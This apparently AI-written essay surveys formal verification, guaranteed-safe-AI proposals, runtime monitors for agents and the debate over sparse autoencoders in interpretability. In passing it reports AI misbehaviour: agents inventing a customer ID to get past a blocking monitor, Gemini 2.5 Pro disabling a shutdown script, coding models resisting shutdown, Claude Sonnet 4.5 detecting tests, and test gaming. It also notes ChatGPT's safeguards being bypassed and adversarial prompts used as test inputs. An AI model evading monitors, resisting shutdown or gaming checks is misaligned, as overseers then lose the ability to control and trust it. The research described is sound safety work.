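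The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system and has full control of the machine. Its makers wrote a specification of everything the kernel may do, then proved that the actual code never does anything else:

$$\text{behaviours of the C code} \subseteq \text{behaviours the specification allows}$$

The proof rules out whole classes of bugs that hackers exploit. According to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, it dates to 2009, and the group has since extended it to the machine code and to security properties. The original proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that the proof left out the start-up code and the parts written in assembly language.

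DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the approach on real vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional hackers first took control of a quadcopter in flight. Engineers then rebuilt its software, proved several of its security properties, and gave the hackers six weeks with all the source code and design documents, but the hackers found no way in. In the next phase, the engineers applied the method to a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. They used seL4 to separate the critical software from an ordinary Linux system running a camera application. The hackers were given administrator rights on the Linux side, but they could not break out of it or disrupt the flight.

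Proving software correct takes a lot of work. Designing and writing the seL4 operating system kernel took about two person-years, proving it correct took another eleven, and the team spent nine more on its tools. A proof also rules out errors only in the parts it covers. When John Regehr's team tested C compilers with random programs, they found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. The team found no errors in the verified part after six years of processor time.

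Fisher and colleagues concluded that engineers should write the code and the proof together, because proving things about existing code is much harder, and should verify only the parts on which security depends. A trained neural network follows neither recommendation, because its weights weren't designed with a proof in mind and nobody knows which of them a proof could ignore.

### Three hundred switches

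Neural networks consist of multiplication, addition and a few simple functions, so the mathematical model that verification requires is easy to write down. Verification is still difficult because there are so many cases to check.

The networks that verification researchers have studied most use ReLU units. A ReLU unit is off and outputs zero when its input is negative, and otherwise it is on and passes the input through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether it ever produces a forbidden output. But $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ patterns.

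Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied 45 networks with 300 units each, early prototypes for a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Checking every pattern separately could require

$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

cases. Their algorithm avoids most of them by putting off the choice between on and off. It looks for an input that would violate the specification and lets some units break the ReLU rule for the time being. It then repairs the broken units one by one, and considers the on and off cases separately only when it has to. If no violating input can exist, the property is proved.

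In this way they proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never reports this when it is close and on a collision course. These networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods had verified. But the problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

### Fast bounds and false alarms

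A quicker approach is to calculate a range that must contain the output. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds. Suppose a tiny network has two identical units and computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

The output is always 0. The simplest method computes a range for each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their difference by $[0 - 1, 1 - 0] = [-1, 1]$. This range is correct but of little use, because the method doesn't account for both units depending on the same $x$.

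Better methods keep that information by expressing each unit in terms of the input. Here both units equal $x$, so the method subtracts $x$ from $x$ and gets exactly 0. It becomes inexact again when a unit could be either on or off. If $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, the method has to enclose the unit between two straight lines:

$$\alpha x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

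The best choice is $\alpha = \tfrac12$, which gives an output range of $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$. Someone trying to prove that the output never exceeds 0.1 would get a false alarm.

Dividing the problem fixes this. For negative $x$ both units are off, for positive $x$ both are on, and in each half the method finds that the output is exactly 0. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how the leading tools compute bounds and, where these are too loose, split the range of inputs or fix one unit as on or off. The tools repeat this until they prove every case or find an input that breaks the property. This procedure, called branch and bound, is often fast, but in a bad case the tool still has to check an exponential number of patterns. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the same dilemma, in which exact methods can't handle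 large networks and approximate ones raise false alarms.

### What current verifiers prove

Developers of neural network verification tools have competed every year since 2020. Eleven teams entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that can't settle a problem scores much better by giving no answer than by guessing.

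A typical problem concerns local robustness. Given an image $x$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, the tool has to prove that no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in each pixel alters the network's answer:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x)$$

Other benchmark problems concern safe control, and the aircraft networks are still among them. The benchmarks also include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The difficulty of verifying it depends less on its size than on how many units could be either on or off. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, nearly all the units stay either on or off, and few cases remain to check. Verifying the same network over a wide range of images would be hopeless. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, still tested their new verifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. *Scaling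 Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies techniques that developers use to spread the training of very large models over many processors. More processors will help, but they can't keep up for long with exponential growth in the number of cases.

A correct proof can fail to hold exactly for the network that runs, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that broke a property only when a small tolerance was allowed. One tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both were right under the rules. The 2026 rules apply the tolerance only to the network's output, and a counterexample that depends on the tolerance no longer counts against a tool that proved the property.

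Apart from rounding errors, formal verification gives the same kind of guarantee for neural networks as for software. When a sound verifier proves that a network is robust around an image, no attacker will find an image in that region that changes the network's answer. But the proof doesn't show that the original answer was right, and it covers only a small region, which contains the images that look the same to a person. Such a region makes little sense for language models, because no small region contains all the ways of asking for help with a cyberattack.

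### Counting a language model's answers

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the weights alone and calculates bounds on the probability that a language model's answer to a single prompt will pass an automatic check.

It builds a tree of possible answers, token by token, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Running the model at each branch gives the exact probability of every next token, and multiplying along a path gives the probability of a whole answer. At any moment,

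$$\text{probability of passing} \;\ge\; \text{total for finished answers that pass}$$

$$\text{probability of passing} \;\le\; 1 - \text{total for finished answers that fail}$$

Suppose the check forbids email addresses from a leaked list. The tool has found harmless answers with a total probability of 0.70 and leaks with a total probability of 0.20. The remaining 0.10 belongs to answers it hasn't finished exploring, so the chance of a harmless answer is certainly between 0.70 and 0.80.

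Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on requests that they had combined with instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour. They called a prompt risky if more than 10% of the model's answers, weighted by probability, would fail the check, and safe otherwise. For 300 prompts per task, the tool proved the following:

| Model | Toxic text: risky | Safe | Undecided | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Undecided |
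|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 155 | 25 | 120 |

The baseline method drew answers at random and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same budget, it proved only 34 of Llama's prompts risky for toxic text, compared with 279 for the main method. Random sampling is less efficient because it keeps drawing the same answers.

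The tool therefore passes the test of advantage, but mostly as a way to prove models unsafe. It was limited to answers of at most 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{160}$ possible answers of that length. The tool works only because most of the probability falls on relatively few of them, and longer answers spread the probability more thinly. The check for toxic text was itself a neural network, so the proof covers what that network would flag, not what a person would find offensive.

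Each proof also covers only one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random and could say with 95% confidence that at least 42% of their adversarial prompts about email addresses were risky for every model. That result is sound, but it applies only to the collection of prompts they built, and attackers can write others.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) made a much larger proposal. It argued that testing alone can never justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compared AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the rate today is below 0.4% per decade, thanks to a better theory of structures.

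"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) proposes a framework in which a safety guarantee needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

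For an AI that schedules electricity on a power grid, the world model would cover demand, weather and the behaviour of the power lines. The specification might require the chance of overloading a line to stay below one in a million. The verifier would check each schedule before it took effect, and if the proof failed, a simpler and more cautious system would take over.

The verifier in this example checks only the schedule, not the AI's weights, so the AI can be arbitrarily large and opaque. This avoids the exponential problem that Katz and colleagues faced, much as the verifier in an interactive proof doesn't have to do the prover's work.

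Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models on a scale. The lowest level has no world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. The levels above it include, in ascending order, simulators that nobody can inspect, models of cause and effect that experts have audited, and models proven to follow from the laws of physics. They also rank specifications, from a panel of human judges up to a complete account of everything people want. Their framework doesn't require the top of either scale.

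They expected the objection that the world is too complicated to model. Part of their answer is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If a policy is proved safe for $n$ steps, and the world model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, then the policy is safe with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

This is accurate, but the guaranteed probability falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With an error rate $\epsilon$ of one in a thousand, it is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. The guarantee also requires knowing $\epsilon$, which no proof can supply.

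### Has the hard part only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular software testing tool, so he has some sympathy for the method he criticizes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verifiers to handle usefully. Proofs that assume exact arithmetic may not apply to it at all, because it computes with rounded numbers. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that Dalrymple's framework doesn't solve the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

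He gave the example of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Biologists don't yet know what much of human RNA does, and he thought the proposal assumed roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Andrew Dickson made similar points at greater length. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson also asked how anyone could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

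The response concedes that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model needs to be cautious rather than exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature itself or having complete data about the starting conditions. The response applies the same idea to DNA. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious test.

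This is a good reply to the claim that a guarantee requires a perfect simulation, but it has a drawback, which the two identical ReLU units illustrate. Their cautious range of $[-1, 1]$ was correct but proved almost nothing. A world model that allows for everything people might do will be equally loose, and the verifier will reject nearly every plan. If the modeller narrows it to get useful answers, only observation can show whether it still covers the real world. The virus test has the same weakness, since it doesn't cover a DNA sequence that codes for a poison.

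The two sides are closer on other points. The response suggests monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a backup controller when events depart from the model. With a good backup, the verifier only has to look a few steps ahead, which weakens Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods. To address his question about which machine a proof describes, the response proposes cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware. But it says the approach is unsuitable for making chatbots safe, because language is too open for anyone to specify harm. It recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and similar systems whose science people understand. Hatfield-Dodds wanted verification to remain part of a wider portfolio.

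The main remaining disagreement is how much of the danger lies in areas that people can model. Verified software could remove much of the danger if most of it comes from attacks on infrastructure. But even the framework's defenders say it would help little if the danger comes from persuasive or deceptive AI models that talk to millions of people.

### A programme changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build this framework through its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. The original plan included money for a team to train specialised AI to do the modelling and proving. ARIA stopped the selection process for that team shortly before applications closed.

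Dalrymple explained why in a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, so a dedicated team had become much less valuable. The programme would instead expand its tools for writing and checking proofs, which would cover software, hardware and the control of physical systems.

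The programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds a political reason. Ammann, by then the director, writes that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning into tools, and it now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

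ARIA dropped one part of its programme because AI was progressing too fast for it, not because it had concluded that verification had failed. The same progress made the rest look more promising. But while the first thesis called for guarantees about what powerful AI does in the world, as a condition of using it at all, the second calls for guarantees mainly about things that AI produces, such as code, chip designs and plans.

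The new aim also relies on other alignment methods more than the old one seemed to. Ammann assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without being trusted blindly, because a checker will examine their proofs. The checker can reject a bad proof, but it can't stop an agent from suggesting a subtly wrong specification, which a tired engineer might miss. How much the agents can help therefore still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, and Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

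### Proofs that AI writes

Formal verification can work well when the specification is clear, as it is in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematics papers by an unreleased model. According to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026), about 45% of them came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For those papers, a reader doesn't have to trust the model or follow the argument. The reader must still confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, but a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

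Mathematics also needs no world model, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't depend on the physical world. Software needs almost none, as long as the hardware works. The main obstacle to verifying software has been the labour involved, which AI is reducing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DafnyPro system produced correct proofs for 86% of the programs in a standard benchmark, 16 percentage points more than the previous best.

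Proof checkers may also be useful in training. A model rewarded for passing a set of tests can learn to pass those tests and nothing else. ARIA points out that a proof has to cover every case, which makes this cheating much harder. But a model could still exploit a gap in the specification, as the sorting program does by returning an empty list.

In all these uses, engineers are applying formal verification as they did with seL4 and the helicopter, and most of the old warnings still apply. In Houkes and Zwart's terms, the transfer is conformist. It secures the software around a model, including the software meant to contain it, but proves nothing about the model itself. The helicopter's engineers didn't prove anything about their Linux system either. They assumed that hackers controlled it and proved that it couldn't reach the flight controls. A developer could treat a language model the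 same way, but the model has to send its answers to somebody, and a kernel can't check whether those answers are true.

### Rules for agents

Many AI systems now act as agents, which book flights, edit files or move money. A company might want a guarantee that its agent always confirms a customer's identity before reading the account. A formal rule for this says that no reading happens until confirmation has happened:

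$$\neg\,\text{read} \;\;\mathcal{W}\;\; \text{confirm}$$

Here $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathcal{W}$ means "unless and until". A careless translator might write $\Diamond\,\text{confirm}$ instead, which means only that confirmation happens at some point. An agent that read the account first and confirmed afterwards would satisfy this formula, so a verifier would correctly report no violation.

Language models often make mistakes of this kind. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and concluded that translation from ordinary language is the main bottleneck. In one benchmark, models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The software accepted 96.1% of the translations by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as well-formed, but only 24.8% were correct. The best specially trained model got 34.2% right. Today's models are much stronger and probably do better, but the review found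 no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

If the rules are right, the usual method is to check each action just before the agent takes it and block any that break a rule. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with customer-service tasks in which this stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and without a violation. Blocking an action doesn't give the agent a safe way to finish the task. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents looked for another, for example by inventing a customer's identification number to get past a check.

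Another system, Agent-C, steers the model towards a permitted action while the model is still writing its next step. GPT-5 followed the rules 83.7% of the time without Agent-C and 100% with it, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The steering and blocking results come from different tasks and rules, so they don't show that steering always beats blocking. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main conclusions as very weak, including the one about blocked actions, which rests on a single study.

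Some checks can run before the agent starts. Another tool, AgentProof, examined 18 agent workflows, which are fixed diagrams of the steps an agent may take, and found that 55% broke a rule about when a person must approve something. It checked diagrams with up to 5,000 steps in less than a second. But most agents decide what to do as they go, so they have no diagram to check in advance. The verified systems in the review handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas an agent may need hundreds to fix a fault in a large program.

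## How did researchers decide when to take up a method and when to drop it?

Researchers often have to choose a method before anyone has tested it properly. They may later drop it for reasons that have little to do with tests, as ARIA did with part of its verification programme. The best-documented case is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), because people who adopted it and then cut back have publicly explained why.

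### From a forum post to a field

The idea was around for years before it became popular. Christopher Potts, in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), an annotated rap about interpretability methods, traces it to Andrew Ng's 2011 course notes and to SPINE, a 2017 project that applied it to lists of numbers representing words. In 2021, Olshausen himself co-wrote a paper that used dictionary learning on a transformer.

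Alignment researchers became interested in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) through work shared within their own field. The index page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* on LessWrong, a forum where many of them publish, lists an interim report from 13 December 2022 and the announcement of Anthropic's first results on 5 October 2023. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began mentioning the bridge in all its answers. Potts thinks this demonstration led the whole field to bet on SAEs, although Anthropic hadn't compared amplifying the latent with simply telling the model to talk about the bridge.

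Open tools then made the method much easier to use. In the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. The website Neuronpedia let anyone type in a sentence and see which latents it activated. Training the Gemma Scope SAEs took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Potts estimates that repeating the training would cost between $210,000 and $350,000, not counting the cost of running Gemma or storing its activations.

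Publications on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, rose steeply over these years. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched for the term in the Web of Science database, and *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted papers at three venues. The field's workshop has also grown, according to *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026).

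| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications in Web of Science | 3 | 9 | 23 | – | – |
| Papers at three venues | – | – | about 27 | 100 | – |
| Submissions to the workshop | – | – | 143 | 320 | 801 |

These figures cover much more than SAEs, and AI wrote some of the recent papers. The share of workshop submissions with a single author rose from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and Arditi and colleagues found that these single-author submissions tended to contain more AI-generated text than the others.

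Potts complained in August 2024 that SAEs had no record of success to justify so much attention. His group then built AxBench, the benchmark on which simple baselines beat SAEs at steering. Kantamneni and colleagues published their negative results on detection in early 2025. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own negative results and announced that it was scaling back its SAE research.

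Potts thinks most negative evaluations had little influence until influential insiders also became critical, and that opinion then became too negative. He works on rival methods and admits to some sour grapes. But Smith and colleagues at DeepMind did consider outside evidence, citing other groups' failures with SAEs in detection, steering and removing knowledge from models.

They also wrote that they were not committing to giving up on SAEs. DeepMind announced a second Gemma Scope in December 2025, and Anthropic used SAE features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Many of the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed date from 2026. The title of a 2026 reply to AxBench says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" at steering, so it is still an open question whether the baselines are better even there. But the usual advice has changed. Lamsiyah and colleagues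 recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when researchers know what they are looking for, and trying plain steering directions before using an SAE.

### A complete account or a useful tool

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, says SAEs attracted the team because they thought the method might lead to an understandable description of any activation, which would have made much other interpretability work easier. Some researchers outside the team hoped to go further with a plan called enumerative safety, in which they would list everything a model represents and check the list for anything dangerous.

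Marks had wanted much less from SAEs, which he treated as a sophisticated way of sorting activations into clusters, with some connection to how the model works. He argued that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough and partial interpretability should be useful already. So the negative results gave him less reason to change his mind about SAEs than they gave people who had hoped for a complete list.

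Smith and colleagues applied a similar test. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with the hardest problems, SAEs should already make something new possible. This is a fair test of a tool, but it may be too strict for the more ambitious plan of listing all of a model's features. A partial list can't rule out hidden dangers, so most of the list's value for safety might come only when it is nearly complete. Still, anyone who makes this argument needs another way to measure progress.

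In the first half of 2024, DeepMind's team had no clear standard for deciding whether to keep working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It designed SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately for a given number of active latents, but it couldn't say how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error meant for anything else. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admits that he didn't learn much in those months. The team learned more by trying SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where linear probes did better. It concluded that SAEs were good for discovering unexpected things but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

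### Why the tests came late

Researchers already knew that interpretability needed better tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim had complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that evaluations largely relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

One likely reason for the delay is that researchers could measure and reduce reconstruction error from the start, whereas a test on a real task needed labelled data and a strong baseline. Cost probably mattered too. Few outsiders could afford to train SAEs on a large model, and most of the prominent negative results appeared within about eight months of Gemma Scope's release.

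Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic also objected to fixed tests on principle, arguing that a field still working out its goals needs room to explore without benchmarks. Potts partly sympathizes, but he began his career in linguistics, where people joke that Noam Chomsky's "Minimalist Program" of 1995 has still not become a theory. He thinks that without benchmarks, well-known groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else struggles to get any.

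These explanations come mostly from people looking back on a choice they now regret or had opposed at the time. The delay of about 16 months between Anthropic's first results and AxBench also wasn't especially long for a new method. Earlier tests might not have changed much, because if the first SAEs had lost to linear probes in 2023, their supporters could reasonably have replied that the method was new and would improve.

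### Simple methods first

By December 2025, DeepMind's team had turned its experience into a general approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability. A researcher starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as preventing models from acting differently when they are being tested. Future models aren't available to study, so the researcher looks for a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and where success would be evidence of progress toward the goal. The researcher then tries the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers, training a probe, or steering. The researcher develops something more complicated only if these fail, and uses the simple methods as baselines. People can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether the work has led to anything testable.

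In the team's main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests but had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that such a direction could include concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could itself cause the misbehaviour, but they doubt this happened here.

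In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. This looked like self-preservation. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

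### What a proxy can miss

Researchers can improve their results on a proxy task without getting any closer to the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss a model that deceived strategically. The team proposes to keep checking whether the proxy still tracks the goal, but this requires much of the judgement that proxies were meant to supplement. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, argues that calls for pragmatic research will stay ambiguous until researchers formally define what counts as a concrete task.

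The blogger yogesh worries in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers will pursue metrics at the expense of understanding. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, so if researchers judge it only against easier methods that ignore the internals, they may drop a project that was teaching them something. This is a real risk, but a proxy task can also test understanding directly. Nanda and colleagues count searching for a model's hidden objective as such a task.

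Researchers also risk stopping basic research before it pays off. In a comment on DeepMind's essay, Richard Ngo pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious steps. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and members of their team disagree about how much of it to do. But they think that researchers enjoy this kind of work and so already do more of it than its value justifies.

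Their main example gives Ngo's side some support. According to the essay, the work on Sonnet 4.5 began when Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful earlier in the work. Nanda and colleagues reply that Lindsey's group is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks, because it has unusually good judgement and is among the first to study each new model, advantages most researchers don't have.

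### The case for full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's essay appeared, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of full understanding in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares simple methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. A developer who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to know when it will stop working.

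Gao thinks this kind of research can measure its progress too. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanations predict and see whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to start with less strict ones. Gao also points to simpler circuits. The circuit for the Mary and John task has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, whereas Gao and colleagues have explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they did this in new models they had trained to be easy to interpret. Gao expects the techniques to extend to existing models, but this is still a guess.

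One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail in a large model, and that if Gao would accept a partial account, it was unclear how the ambitious programme differed from the pragmatic one. Another thought the ambitious programme was worth keeping because deeper understanding might be harder for models to evade. When developers optimise against a simple signal, this commenter argued, they encourage models to hide what it detects.

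Potts also defends long-term research, noting that DeepMind's team gave full reverse-engineering only about four years when it might take forty or four hundred. But in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) concedes that he has no clear safety success to point to. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internals to find or fix the problem. In *On optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire is more confident that researchers can understand the most advanced models, but its business depends on their being able to do so.

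*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) suggests combining the two programmes. Researchers would train an AI assistant on a measurable task, such as predicting a model's behaviour from its activations, and make it pass the information through a short list of concepts that people can read. This keeps the sparse features but for a new reason, which is that people can inspect them, even if they are not the features the model uses.

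The two camps disagree less than they seem to in this debate. Nanda and colleagues want full reverse-engineering to continue as one of several approaches, so they and their critics disagree mainly about what the next researcher to join the field should work on.

### Bringing in other scientists

Researchers can also borrow from a science by hiring its scientists. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that developers who train AI on people's judgements need to know when those judgements are reliable. Hearing both sides of a debate, for instance, might improve a good judge but make a biased one more biased. Irving and Askell proposed studying this with people in place of the AI debaters, so that the limits of current models wouldn't hold the research back. They wanted researchers who could design careful experiments on human reasoning, and thought a background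 in machine learning wouldn't be necessary. OpenAI began hiring for this work, and Irving and Askell mentioned regular meetings with social scientists in their announcement.

Barnes and Christiano's experiments with debates between people were valuable because they exposed obfuscated arguments, a problem that complexity theorists then spent years trying to deal with. It is hard to tell how much recruiting social scientists contributed to this, since AI researchers could also run such debates. Only a few studies have so far offered answers to the central question in the call for social scientists, whether people are good enough judges. One of them, by Carro and colleagues in 2026, found a modest improvement.

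The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) has recruited more widely since 2022. One of its clearest results came from Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, who brought in computational mechanics, a theory of how to predict a process whose state is hidden. In 2024 they and their colleagues trained small transformers on sequences generated by such processes. They found that a linear map could recover, from the residual stream, the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state. Gao lists computational mechanics among the promising directions for interpretability. Shai did part of the work as a PIBBSS affiliate, but he had started it with other funding, so he might well have done it without the fellowship.

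Riechers had trained in computational mechanics before applying it to AI, but other methods have spread without an expert bringing them into the field. Researchers twice derived activation patching from published work. Vig and colleagues took it from mediation analysis, and Potts recounts that Atticus Geiger independently arrived at it from a 2018 paper on causal models. Sparse coding had an expert, Olshausen, but other people's work made it popular.

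Researchers seem able to learn an algorithm from papers alone, but they are less reliable at picking up the warnings. Vig and colleagues cited the 2005 paper on recanting witnesses, but nobody fully worked out what the problem meant for transformers until 2026. When economists such as Bergemann and Morris wrote about AI themselves, they stated explicitly where their theorems might not apply. Their training may explain the difference, but they were also writing later, when more problems with borrowed methods were known.
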